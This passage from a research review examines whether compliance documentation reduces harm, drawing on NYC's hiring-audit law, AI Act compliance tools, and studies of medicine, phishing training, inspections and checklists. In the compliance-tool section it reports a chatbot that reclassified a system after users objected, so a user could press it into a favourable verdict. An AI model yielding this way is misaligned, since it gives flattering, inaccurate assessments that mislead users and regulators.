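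The deception and nuisance claims would affect companies differently. A company can avoid deceiving the public by making its safeguards match its assurances, or by giving fewer and vaguer assurances. SB 53 limits the second option by requiring large developers to publish a framework, but they can still word it cautiously. Vague wording helps less against the nuisance claim, which depends on whether OpenAI's conduct endangered the public.

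Florida's attorney general made similar claims against OpenAI in June 2026. The state argues that OpenAI deceptively marketed ChatGPT as safe, created a public nuisance by selling it, and breached its duty of care to consumers, according to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, a summary by the privacy group EPIC. Florida also wants to hold Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable.

In another case, four non-profit groups are citing companies' warnings of danger rather than their assurances of safety. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in California against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, quotes the companies and their leaders on the risk of catastrophe. One quotation comes from the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, which warned that the whole insurance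 industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies include such warnings partly so that investors cannot later accuse them of hiding the risks, but the non-profits cite this one as proof that Anthropic knows how dangerous its work is.

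## Does AI compliance documentation reduce harm?

Nobody seems to have measured whether the documents required by AI laws reduce harm. The main European duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet, and the American state laws on frontier models are less than a year old. The nearest thing to a test is a New York City law on hiring software, which has required employers to publish audits since July 2023. The rest of the evidence comes from interviews with people who work on AI, a study of compliance tools and a theoretical model.

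### New York's hiring law

Local Law 144 covers employers in New York City that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. Every year the employer must hire an independent auditor to compare how the tool treats people of different sexes and races. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

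The auditor's main figure is the impact ratio. If 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the women's impact ratio is 40 percent divided by 50 percent, or 0.8. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination, though only as a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose software advanced men at ten times the rate of women could comply by publishing that result, although it would risk a lawsuit under other laws.

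In the autumn of 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates, spending up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask whether the students had missed any documents. The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit report.

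Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so the numbers do not establish that about 95 percent of employers were breaking it. The law applies only if the employer relies on the software's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If an employer gives the score 40 percent of the weight, experience 40 percent and an interview 20 percent, the law does not apply on a literal reading, because the score does not outweigh experience. An employer that gives the same software's score only 12 percent and eight other criteria 11 percent each needs an audit.

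An employer with no audit on its website may use no software of the kind the law regulates, or may have decided that the law does not cover how it uses that software. It may also be looking for an auditor, have posted the report where nobody can find it, or have read the results and kept them private. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them, and although all 23 may have been right, no outsider could check.

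These figures cover only the law's first months, and most of the employers were in the sample because they had hired graduates of one university. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. This longer search found more audits, 116 in 44 reports. Only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, had published one, although an industry report found that more than 98 percent of these companies use software to manage job applications. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap is suggestive at most.

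### What the audits measured

The published results looked good at first, with Wright and colleagues finding only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of audits.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the 53 percent figure does not mean that half of the tools discriminate. The reports in the first study contained about 30 ratios each, because auditors calculate one for each sex, each race and each combination. If 2.3 percent of ratios fell below 0.8 at random, about half of the reports would contain at least one ratio that low. Some of the groups are also very small, so a low ratio can easily be due to chance.

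Missing information is a bigger problem. In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Suppose software selects 50 percent of men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9. Suppose another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the software rejected them all, the women's rate would be 45 out of 120, or 37.5 percent, and the ratio would fall to 0.75. If it selected all 20 women, the ratio would rise to 1.08.

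Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing. In the unlikely worst case that every missing applicant belonged to the group in question, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they spread the missing applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the figure was 28 percent.

Some audits hardly examined the software. The law lets auditors use test data if an employer has too few real applicants for a statistically meaningful result, and 16 percent of the reports did so. In some of these, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores average out to about the same for every group, so such an audit will almost certainly find no serious bias, whatever the software does to real people. The employer can still present the independent auditor's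 report, with its reassuring ratios, as evidence.

Even an audit based on data from real applicants may reveal little about the employer that publishes it. Auditors may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and readers often cannot tell how much came from that employer. If one company rejects everyone who scores below 50 and another rejects everyone who scores below 80, the same software may affect their applicants very differently.

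### Enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential cases. When they called the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring software, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department.

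The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations and promised to route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, ask employers to demonstrate their tools. A demonstration would be an improvement because an inspector would see the software at work instead of reading a summary of it.

Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published in 2025. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since become more aggressive, with a new commissioner, more money and more staff. But it describes the department's work across all consumer and labour law, and does not establish that the department has fined anybody over a hiring audit.

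DLA Piper responded to the Comptroller's findings by recommending that employers list their hiring tools, obtain an audit that meets the requirements of Local Law 144, check their public notices and keep an organised record of their compliance. None of these recommendations covers what to do if the software turns out to be biased. The advice is legally sound, since the law does not require employers to do anything about bias except publish it.

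Nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination. A researcher could compare hiring by race and sex in New York and in nearby cities before and after July 2023, but would need to know which employers used the software, and that can't be determined from the disclosures the law requires. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for its New York jobs. Its applicants may be better or worse off, depending on how biased its recruiters are, which the law does not require anyone to audit.

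### Practice inside companies

Interviews with staff can reveal whether a company's documents affect its work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry, covering 2019 to August 2025. "Responsible AI" here includes fairness, privacy, safety and the ability to explain what a system does. Interviews were the main method in 106 studies, with an average of 27 participants. Only two studies used controlled experiments. Such research can show what people say they do and what hinders them, but it can rarely measure the effect on the public.

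More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give this work lower priority than developing and releasing products. Staff said they had time only for a superficial evaluation, and many feared their work was becoming a "check-the-box" exercise. In regulated fields such as finance, recruitment and health care, several studies found that organisations formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. In other studies, staff ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then chose some to justify the model.

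A team with two days to evaluate a model may fill in a form badly for lack of time, even if it cares only about safety and not about producing proof of compliance. But the desire for proof can contribute to the lack of time, because a manager who needs a completed form for the file has little reason to pay for a third day.

For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) held one-hour structured interviews with 15 people in Ireland and the UK whose companies use AI in their main business. Participants said that existing compliance processes were largely about maintaining documentation and less about its quality. Company bonuses often depended on obtaining a certificate. In some cases, auditors discussed their findings with the company before writing the official report, so the company could respond before there was any audit trail.

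These incentives directly reward getting the certificate, much as a bonus for finishing on time rewards punctuality in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of a building contractor. Participants thought that employees and auditors could do the bare minimum, or even lie, and still collect the reward. The researchers did not measure how often this happened. The participants' example was ISO 27001, a certificate for information security, so the finding is about an existing practice that may carry over to AI compliance. The researchers also chose participants from their own professional networks, and only two of the 15 mentioned the financial pressure on auditors to approve a company.

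McCormack and colleagues report that compliance teams were often cut off from the technical departments, which saw the documents as an administrative distraction and wanted somebody else to maintain them. A compliance officer in that position can check that a risk assessment exists but may be unable to tell whether it is accurate.

### Tools that check compliance

A small company that cannot afford a lawyer may use an online tool meant to check whether its system complies with the EU AI Act. The most popular such tool had about 344,000 visits in May 2026. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) found 45 of these tools and examined 12 in detail. Companies, universities, non-profit organisations, an individual developer and the European Commission made them. The researchers also wrote six imaginary cases, including CV-screening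 software and a spam filter, and ran each through eight of the questionnaire-based tools, producing 48 reports.

Ten of the 12 tools covered the rules on which systems the Act bans or classifies as high-risk. Only four or five covered each of the duties that follow from a high-risk classification, such as managing risk, controlling data quality, keeping logs and protecting the system from attack. A questionnaire can easily establish that software ranks job applicants, but only tests on real data can establish that the ranking is accurate.

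The reports were also vague. On average, 65 percent of the sentences in a report contained a word such as "may" or "likely". Some of this caution is proper, because how the law applies often depends on facts the tool does not have, but the reports seldom specified which fact would settle the question. Of 220 sentences with words such as "must" or "should", 168 did not tell the user what to do. Most of those stated a legal duty without explaining how to fulfil it, although the makers of some tools promise only a statement of duties.

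One chatbot told the researchers that a system was illegal, then reclassified it as high-risk when they objected. The second answer was correct, but a user whose system really was illegal could object just as easily. Anyone who wanted a favourable classification in their compliance file could keep arguing until the chatbot gave one.

Tao and colleagues warn of a "false sense of compliance". They studied the tools, not the people who use them, so the warning is a reasonable inference about what might happen. A developer could also use such a tool well, by learning from a free questionnaire that the Act covers its product and then hiring an expert.

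### A person to take the blame

The AI Act also requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. A human reviewer may catch the system's mistakes, but also gives the company somebody to blame for them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs the blame for a system that he or she could barely control, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In a 2022 article, the legal and policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight such policies require, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable.

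A recruiter with two hours to review 400 rejections recommended by hiring software would have 18 seconds for each applicant. The company would have a record that a person approved every rejection, and if one turned out to be discriminatory, the record would name the recruiter. The number of approvals doesn't measure whether the review protects applicants. To find out, the company could add some applications that the software had wrongly rejected and count how many the recruiter rescued.

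Human review may prevent a good deal of harm if the reviewer has enough time, the relevant information and the authority to overrule the software. If a law requires a reviewer but not these conditions, the company can decide whether to provide them.

Under New York's Local Law 144, involving a person in a hiring decision can remove the need for an audit, because the requirement depends on how much weight the employer gives the software. Some employers told job seekers that they did not rely solely on automated tools. Wright and colleagues point out that this does not by itself exempt them, because the law also covers software that is given more weight than any other factor. An outsider cannot tell from such a statement how recruiters actually use the score.

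### Meeting the floor and stopping

Burnat and Davidson built their model to explain how a vendor can satisfy every visible requirement and still do too little about harm. The model has one vendor of an AI system, one customer that uses it and a regulator. In their worked example, the main variables are:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Chance of harm if the vendor does nothing | 0.6 |
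| e | Mitigation: how far the vendor lowers that chance | The vendor chooses |
| t | Auditability: how easy the vendor makes it to find evidence of harm | The vendor chooses, but customers require at least 0.2 |
| m | How much the customer monitors the system after buying it | The customer chooses |
| s | Cost to the customer of switching to another vendor | 9 or 1 |
| Δ | Extra exposure to penalties that independent audits create | 0 or 1 |

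All the other parameters, such as the size of the penalty, equal 1. Events happen in this order:

1. The vendor chooses its auditability and its mitigation.
2. The customer buys the system if its auditability is at least 0.2, and decides how much to monitor it.
3. Harm occurs with probability θ − e. If there is evidence of it, the regulator penalises the vendor.

The chance that evidence emerges is p = 1 − exp(−t − m), so it rises with the vendor's auditability and with the customer's monitoring. The vendor's total cost is:

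t²/2 + e²/2 + (θ − e)(p + Δ)

The first two terms are what the vendor spends on auditability and mitigation, and the third is the penalty it expects. The vendor chooses an auditability of exactly 0.2. Any more would cost money and make a penalty more likely. It increases its mitigation until the next unit costs more than the penalty it avoids, which happens when e is roughly equal to p + Δ. In other words, it tries about as hard as it is likely to be caught. (It goes slightly further, because a safer system also gives the customer less reason to monitor.)

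The customer monitors only if it can act on what it finds, such as by demanding compensation or leaving. High switching costs make threats to do so less credible. In the model, a switching cost of s reduces the customer's ability to recover its losses to 1/(1 + s) of what it would otherwise be, which is half when s is 1 and a tenth when s is 9.

| Setting | s | Δ | Monitoring (m) | Mitigation (e) | Expected harm |
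|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High switching costs, no independent audit | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Portability, meaning lower switching costs | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Portability and independent audit | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The best mitigation level for society in this example is 0.6, which removes all the harm. In the first two settings, the vendor exactly meets the customer's requirement, but its mitigation is well below 0.6. A customer that looked only at auditability would see no difference between the three settings.

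The last row combines two reforms, but portability contributes nothing to its result. Burnat and Davidson calculate that independent audits eliminate the harm once Δ reaches about 0.42, however expensive it is to switch vendors. The example sets Δ at 1, which adds as much exposure as certain detection would. An auditor the vendor can influence would add much less exposure.

The same formulas imply that documentation can reduce harm more than the term "proxy compliance" suggests. Suppose that customers never monitor and nobody audits independently. With no requirement for auditability, the vendor does nothing and the chance of harm is 60 percent. The requirement of 0.2 lowers it to 42 percent, a requirement of 0.5 would lower it to 21 percent, and one of about 0.92 would eliminate it. A strict enough rule about evidence would therefore prevent harm without any auditor. But t measures how much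 the vendor's disclosures help others find harm, not the length of its documentation. An audit based on random scores would add nothing to t, although it might satisfy New York's law.

These results are theoretical. Burnat and Davidson chose the parameters and describe the example as illustrative rather than calibrated, so the zero in the table is not a forecast. The model also leaves out competing vendors and the vendor's reputation. Its oddest assumption is that the customer can see how much mitigation the vendor has done before buying, yet bases its decision only on auditability. That may be true of a public body that has to follow a procurement checklist. But a customer that refused to buy dangerous systems would push the vendor to do more mitigation, as informed customers do in Shavell's analysis.

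Burnat and Davidson cite a 2025 study as evidence that fits the model. In it, Wang and colleagues scored AI companies on their voluntary commitments to the White House. Burnat and Davidson report that the study found widespread partial compliance and companies that reported on their commitments through marketing. One would expect this pattern if companies did only what others could see, but also if they were merely slow or disorganised. Scores based on public disclosures measure reporting more directly than safety, so a high or low score may not reflect the quality of a company's safeguards.

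### What the documents made possible

A document that a company produces only for show can still be useful because other people can read it. Gerchick and colleagues found all the problems they identified in New York's audits, including the random scores, by reading the audits. The Comptroller's staff could discover what the city had missed because they could check the same 32 audits. Before Local Law 144, an employer could have used the same software without any outsider knowing how it treated different groups.

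But the law made outside criticism harder than necessary by not creating a central archive. Some employers or auditors replaced each old audit with the new one at the same web address, so Gerchick and colleagues had to make permanent copies and publish a list of them. Students in the earlier study visited an average of 19 web pages in search of each audit report and often found nothing, so a job seeker with several applications to finish is unlikely to try.

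Legal duties also seem to have prompted more testing inside companies. In studies from before about 2022, many participants said they had never tested a system for fairness, or had done so only after a public scandal. Since 2023, many have described regular procedures, according to Deng and colleagues. Different studies interviewed different people, so part of the change may reflect who took part. But one study interviewed the same 26 people in both 2020 and 2023, and they too described a shift towards treating AI ethics as important.

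Staff who wanted to do this work often cited the law to get money for it. They presented testing as a condition of selling in a regulated market, which persuaded managers unmoved by ethical arguments. European participants often traced their knowledge of privacy and security to the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Some companies reorganised in anticipation of the AI Act, before they could be penalised under it. The interviews are not enough to separate the effect of these laws from that of customers' demands or the publicity about AI, but participants frequently named regulation as a reason.

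Writing things down can also change what people notice. Designers and product teams who used a Google guidebook said it revealed risks to customers that they had overlooked. Other companies now keep databases of user-reported failures so that teams can see how a system behaves after release. Good documentation of this kind counts towards some employees' performance reviews. This resembles the bonuses for certificates in the Irish and British interviews, but a record of real failures is much harder to produce without looking at the system.

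Testing helps the public only if somebody acts on the results. A senior data analyst told McCormack and colleagues that in businesses such as finance and insurance, analysts who find bias in a model give senior leaders several versions with different balances between bias and profit. The leaders then choose according to their financial targets, the analyst said.

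## Where harm can be measured, do legally driven controls reduce it?

Hospitals count deaths and insurers count injured workers, so researchers in those fields can compare rates of harm among similar people or firms under different rules. In contrast, nobody can count the money launderers that banks miss, and hardly anyone has tried to count the people an AI risk assessment protects.

### Patients who cannot sue

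In the US military's health system, active-duty personnel treated by military doctors on a base cannot sue the doctors or the government for malpractice. Their family members and retired personnel can sue over their own care. Anyone sent to a civilian hospital under contract can also sue, including active-duty personnel.

Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these differences to estimate how much hospital treatment is due to the threat of lawsuits. Their data covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013, according to NBER's summary of the research, *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018). Because base hospitals might be cheaper for everybody, they compared the savings on soldiers with the savings on family members, who can sue in both places. Suppose that treating a soldier costs $9,500 on base and $11,000 in a civilian hospital, while treating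 a family member costs $10,000 and $11,000. Base hospitals then save $1,500 on soldiers and $1,000 on family members. The extra $500, or about 5 percent, would be the effect of immunity from lawsuits.

The figures in that example are invented, but Frakes and Gruber found a difference of about 5 percent. They got a similar result when some base hospitals closed, which moved soldiers from places where they could not sue to places where they could. The difference was largest in diagnosis, where patients who could not sue had 22 percent less testing. These patients did not die or return to hospital measurably more often.

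Doctors therefore did more when patients could sue, with no visible benefit to them. Frakes and Gruber call the evidence "suggestive", which seems right. Soldiers are young and healthy, so few of them die in hospital, and the study could easily miss the benefit of a test that occasionally saves a life. Military doctors are also more likely than others to be salaried, which gives them less financial reason to order tests. But a doctor who treats soldiers and their families on the same ward may treat them all alike out of habit, and then the true effect of lawsuits is larger than 5 percent.

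Hospital quality is another complication. Frakes, Gruber and Justicz (2023), in *Public and Private Options in Practice*, found that women who gave birth off base had notably better outcomes and received slightly more treatment. The comparison with family members removes differences in hospital quality only if they affect soldiers and families equally. The legal contrast has also narrowed since the study that made this comparison. According to Task & Purpose, a 2019 law lets troops claim compensation from a review board, though they still cannot sue.

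*Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) examined elderly Americans treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990, a group missing from the military data. Reforms that directly reduced doctors' liability cut spending by 5 to 9 percent, without substantial effects on deaths or complications. These patients were sick enough for bad care to affect their death rate, so the result makes it less likely that Frakes and Gruber missed a large benefit only because soldiers are healthy.

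### The fetal heart monitor

During labour, a nurse or midwife can listen to the baby's heartbeat at set intervals, or an electronic monitor can record it continuously. The monitor produces a complete tracing that a lawyer can examine years later, whereas listening leaves only the nurse's notes. Continuous monitors spread in the 1970s, and American hospitals now use them in more than 85 percent of labours (De Vries, Kane Low and colleagues, *When Evidence Fails to Change Practice*, 2025).

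*Intermittent Auscultation for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Surveillance* reports that 13 randomised trials with more than 37,000 women have compared the two methods. The table gives the pooled results from *Need for more evidence in the prevention and management of perinatal asphyxia*, except for the cerebral palsy figure, which comes from an earlier pooling described in *Reducing stillbirths*. A relative risk of 0.5 means the outcome was half as common with continuous monitoring.

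| Outcome | Relative risk with continuous monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Death of the baby around birth | 0.86 | 0.59–1.23 |
| Seizures in the newborn | 0.50 | 0.31–0.80 |
| Cerebral palsy | 1.74 | 0.97–3.11 |
| Caesarean | 1.63 | 1.29–2.07 |
| Birth with instruments such as forceps | 1.15 | 1.01–1.33 |

Continuous monitoring clearly led to more operations and fewer seizures, but it did not detectably reduce deaths or cerebral palsy. Cerebral palsy was more common with monitoring, though that could be chance.

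The importance of the seizures is disputed. *Continuous Electronic Fetal Monitoring during Labor*, a fierce critique, assumes that about 3 babies in 1,000 have seizures. Halving that rate prevents 1.5 per 1,000, so hospitals must monitor 667 women to prevent one seizure, which leads to 15 more caesareans. The critique dismisses the benefit as "ephemeral" because nobody has followed the children long enough to learn whether it lasts, but the lack of data doesn't show that the benefit is worthless.

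Defenders of monitoring have a better argument about deaths, because most of those in the trials may have had causes that no monitor could detect. *A study of an intelligent system to support decision making* cites a pooled analysis which found that monitoring reduced the odds of death from lack of oxygen during labour by 58 percent. The confidence interval ran from 2 to 83 percent, so the benefit could be large or almost nothing. Even for all deaths, the trials do not rule out a reduction of 41 percent. One obstetrician told De Vries and colleagues that a mother can recover emotionally from an unwanted caesarean but not from watching her baby die.

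Hospital records without a trial would not show whether fetal monitoring reduces harm. *Long-term neurological health of the term offspring born via cesarean section* found no link between caesareans prompted by worrying fetal heart tracings and later cerebral palsy. That could be because most of the alarms were false or because the operations worked.

### Does litigation explain the monitor?

De Vries and colleagues spent 121 hours observing a maternity unit in a large American teaching hospital and formally interviewed six of its staff. Fear of lawsuits came up often. Obstetricians have a saying that the only caesarean you get sued for is the one you don't do. Members of the same team had earlier found that courts usually side with common practice when it conflicts with the medical evidence. A doctor who follows professional guidelines and listens to the fetal heartbeat at intervals can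 therefore lose a lawsuit because an expert witness points out that everybody else uses a monitor.

But not all the staff thought that a tracing protects them. One obstetrician described a study in which experts read a set of tracings and approved of the care, then read the same tracings six months later with a bad outcome attached and said the doctors should have acted differently. Kamin and Rachlinski found the same hindsight bias in their students. A complete record gives the plaintiff's expert more to criticise, so the monitor's value as proof of care is uncertain, even if fear of lawsuits helped make it popular.

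The monitor is also convenient, because a nurse can watch several patients on a central screen and fill in the chart later by scrolling back through the tracing. Many young doctors have never learned to do without it, and one medical student had not heard of intermittent listening after five weeks on the unit. With nearly 40 doctors and 200 nurses on changing shifts, a doctor may trust a tracing more than the notes of a nurse they have never met.

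The hospital's change to its electronic records is the best evidence that lawsuits only partly explain the use of continuous monitoring. The system used to order it automatically for every patient. A committee of doctors, nurses and midwives changed the default to intermittent listening and required staff to give a reason for choosing anything else. Staff then used intermittent listening more often, although malpractice law had not changed, so some of the monitoring that had seemed defensive was due to the default setting. Still, this was a teaching hospital with its own lawyers, and one obstetrician thought that doctors in private practice had to be more careful.

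### Training as proof of diligence

A phishing email tricks its reader into clicking a link that steals a password or installs harmful software. Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a lesson to anyone who clicks, both to improve security and to satisfy regulators and insurers. After a real breach, the employer can produce a dated list of everyone it trained.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested phishing lessons on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, in 2023. The hospital randomly assigned employees to five groups and sent each person one fake phishing email a month for eight months. People who clicked saw a different kind of lesson in each of four groups, and an error page in the fifth, the control group.

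Averaged over the ten emails in the study, trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, about 12 percent against 14 percent. If an attacker sends such an email to 20 employees who decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is about 95 percent without training and 92 percent with it. The choice of email mattered far more than the training. Under 2 percent of recipients fell for a message about their Outlook password, but 31 percent fell for one about vacation policy.

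More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent of them. Those who had completed an interactive lesson were about 19 percent less likely to click later than those who had not. The interactive lesson probably taught them something. If the difference arose only because careful people finish lessons, people who finished the plain web page should also have done better than those who closed it, and they did not.

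The hospital also required general security training every year. On average, 83.7 percent of employees were up to date, a figure that would look good in an audit. Yet employees who had just taken the course clicked about as often as those who were overdue, having last taken it more than a year earlier. This part of the study was not randomised, and the overdue employees may have differed in other ways, but a useful course should have produced some difference between the groups.

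Other experiments have produced worse results. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) describes a 15-month study in which half of the participants saw a lesson if they clicked on a phishing email. In that half, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the other half. Ho and colleagues report that in a later experiment by some of the same researchers, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), training helped a little, but no more than an email that warned of consequences for failing again. The training may do little more than remind people that phishing exists.

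Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, followed 19,341 university employees through 17 fake emails. Everyone who clicked on an email saw a page with a lesson. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next one 20 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for everyone else. Most of this gap reflected lasting differences between people, but clicking and seeing the lesson still seemed to raise the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The study cannot separate the effect of the lesson from that of the click. Pages that explained how to report an email, or how attackers exploit emotion, largely removed this increase.

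*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports the main contrary result, that training reduced susceptibility by 52 percent within six to eight months. This finding relies on a decline over the year, and the study's design did not fully rule out other explanations. In the San Diego study, switching from the vacation email to the password email would have cut clicks by more than 90 percent even if nobody had learned anything.

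### Harassment programmes

American employers adopted sexual harassment training and grievance procedures partly to defend themselves in court, and the Supreme Court rewarded them for this in its 1998 rulings. According to *Why Sexual Harassment Programs Backfire* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2020), lawyers first designed the grievance procedures to intercept victims who were planning to sue.

Harassment is hard to measure because training can increase complaints by teaching people to recognise it. Dobbin and Kalev (2019), in *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs*, instead used the number of women in management, reasoning that harassment drives women out of their jobs. They asked 805 private employers when they adopted each programme, and matched the answers with federal workforce data from 1971 to 2002. The analysis compares each employer with itself over time and adjusts for trends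 in its state and industry.

| Programme | Employers that had it by 2002 | Change in women managers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Grievance procedure | 98% | Where women managers were fewest: black women −14%, Hispanic and Asian American women −10%; no clear change for white women |
| Training for managers | 82% | White women +6%, black and Asian American women +5%, Hispanic women +2% |
| Training for all employees | 64% | White women −5%; no clear change for other groups |

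These percentage changes are relative to small starting shares. Black women were 1.8 percent of managers in the average workplace in 2002, so a 14 percent fall from that level would be about a quarter of a percentage point.

Dobbin and Kalev attribute the different results of employee and manager training to their content. Employee training usually lists forbidden behaviour and treats men as suspects, which some of them resent. Manager training treats managers as people who can spot trouble and stop it. Dobbin and Kalev think grievance procedures fail because women who complain often suffer retaliation and rarely see the harasser moved. In one survey of federal workers, two-thirds of the women who had complained reported retaliation.

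These estimates are much weaker evidence than those from the phishing experiment. Nobody assigned the programmes at random, so an employer might have created a grievance procedure after a scandal that was already driving women away. Promotions and hiring also affect the number of women managers. *The limits of using grievance procedures to combat workplace discrimination* found that a 10 percent rise in sex-based complaints changed women's share of hires or departures by less than 1 percent. That suggests grievance procedures are useless rather than harmful, although the study measured how much people used a procedure, not the effect of introducing one.

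Nearly every employer had adopted the programme with the least evidence in its favour. Fewer had adopted the training that seemed to work, even though it would also have looked good in court.

### Factories that inspectors visited at random

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine (2012) described a study of these inspections to Congress in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*. Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 inspected firms with 409 that had been eligible but not chosen. Each firm in the second group was in the same industry and region as an inspected firm and as close as possible to it in size.

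Injuries fell by 9.4 percent at the inspected firms relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. The improvement seemed to last for at least five years. The inspections had no detectable effect on employment, payroll or sales, and 4.4 percent of the inspected firms had closed by 2006, compared with 5.6 percent of the others.

Levine and colleagues counted workers' compensation claims, because an inspection doesn't change anyone's reasons for recording those. They didn't use the injury logs that the law requires firms to keep, because inspectors often find these logs incomplete and order firms to improve them. A firm may therefore record more injuries after an inspection while suffering fewer. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled after the government imposed multi-million-dollar fines on a few plants for poor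 record-keeping.

This study is the best evidence that a legal control can reduce harm, but it doesn't show which part of the inspection did so. Firms may have fixed violations, learned from the inspector or just become more alert. California's inspectors looked at workplaces as well as paperwork, so the study is stronger evidence for inspection than for record-keeping. It also covers only single-site firms with at least ten employees. Older studies of inspections, which didn't use random selection, had mixed results.

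### Plans that companies write for themselves

A law can also require a company to make its own plan for reducing a harm. In the 1990s, 14 American states did this for toxic chemicals. Each factory had to review its production and choose its own goals and procedures.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, found that factories required by law to write plans for reducing pollution cut their toxic releases by more than factories elsewhere, even though it seems they could have complied by filing a plan that changed nothing. They were also more likely to change their processes to produce less waste. The study followed just over 31,000 factories, comparing those in states with such laws to those in states without them.

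The main doubt is about the data, because factories report their own releases to the federal inventory that Bennear used. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that reported releases depend partly on whether regulators can verify them. A factory whose plan promised a reduction might have reported one by changing how it calculated its releases. States that cared enough to pass such a law may also have pressed factories in other ways. But the changes in production make it less likely that the whole improvement came from changes in reporting.

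A review of production can plausibly reduce pollution even if the law requires nothing more. An engineer who has to list where a solvent goes may notice that the factory is paying for solvent that evaporates. Filling in the form requires someone to look at the process, just as recording the thickness of each brake pad on the forklift sheet requires someone to look at the brakes.

### One checklist, two results

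Surgical teams can use a short checklist before, during and after an operation to confirm details such as the patient's identity, the incision site and the number of sponges. In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues reported on eight hospitals in eight cities around the world that had introduced the checklist. The death rate fell from 1.5 percent in about 3,700 operations before the change to 0.8 percent in nearly 4,000 after it, and the rate of serious complications fell from 11 to 7 percent.

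Ontario then required its hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical checklist, and the hospitals reported rates above 90 percent. David Urbach and colleagues compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 Ontario hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital introduced a checklist. They reported in 2014 that the adjusted death rate was 0.71 percent before and 0.65 percent after, a difference that could easily be chance. Complications hardly changed.

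Ontario's results are compatible with a modest benefit, such as a fall of about 20 percent in the odds of death, but not with anything like the halving that Haynes's team found. Ontario's hospitals were safer to begin with, so they had less to gain. Neither study had a control group of hospitals without a checklist, and the eight hospitals in Haynes's study may have been improving anyway.

How the hospitals introduced the checklist may matter more. The first eight hospitals worked with researchers who trained local staff and collected the results. Ontario hospitals had to report that their teams used the checklist, but a nurse can tick every box without anyone stopping to listen, and the published rate of use would be the same.

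### What separates the successes from the failures

Outside checking is the most obvious difference. California's inspectors visited the workplace, whereas nobody outside the San Diego hospital would normally ask whether its phishing lessons worked. The Italian banks fit this explanation, since the extra reports they filed after an inspection were about as good as their earlier ones. But training for managers seems to have helped without any inspector. Expert witnesses do examine fetal tracings very closely after a bad birth, but checking only the record, and only after the harm, gives staff a reason to improve the record.

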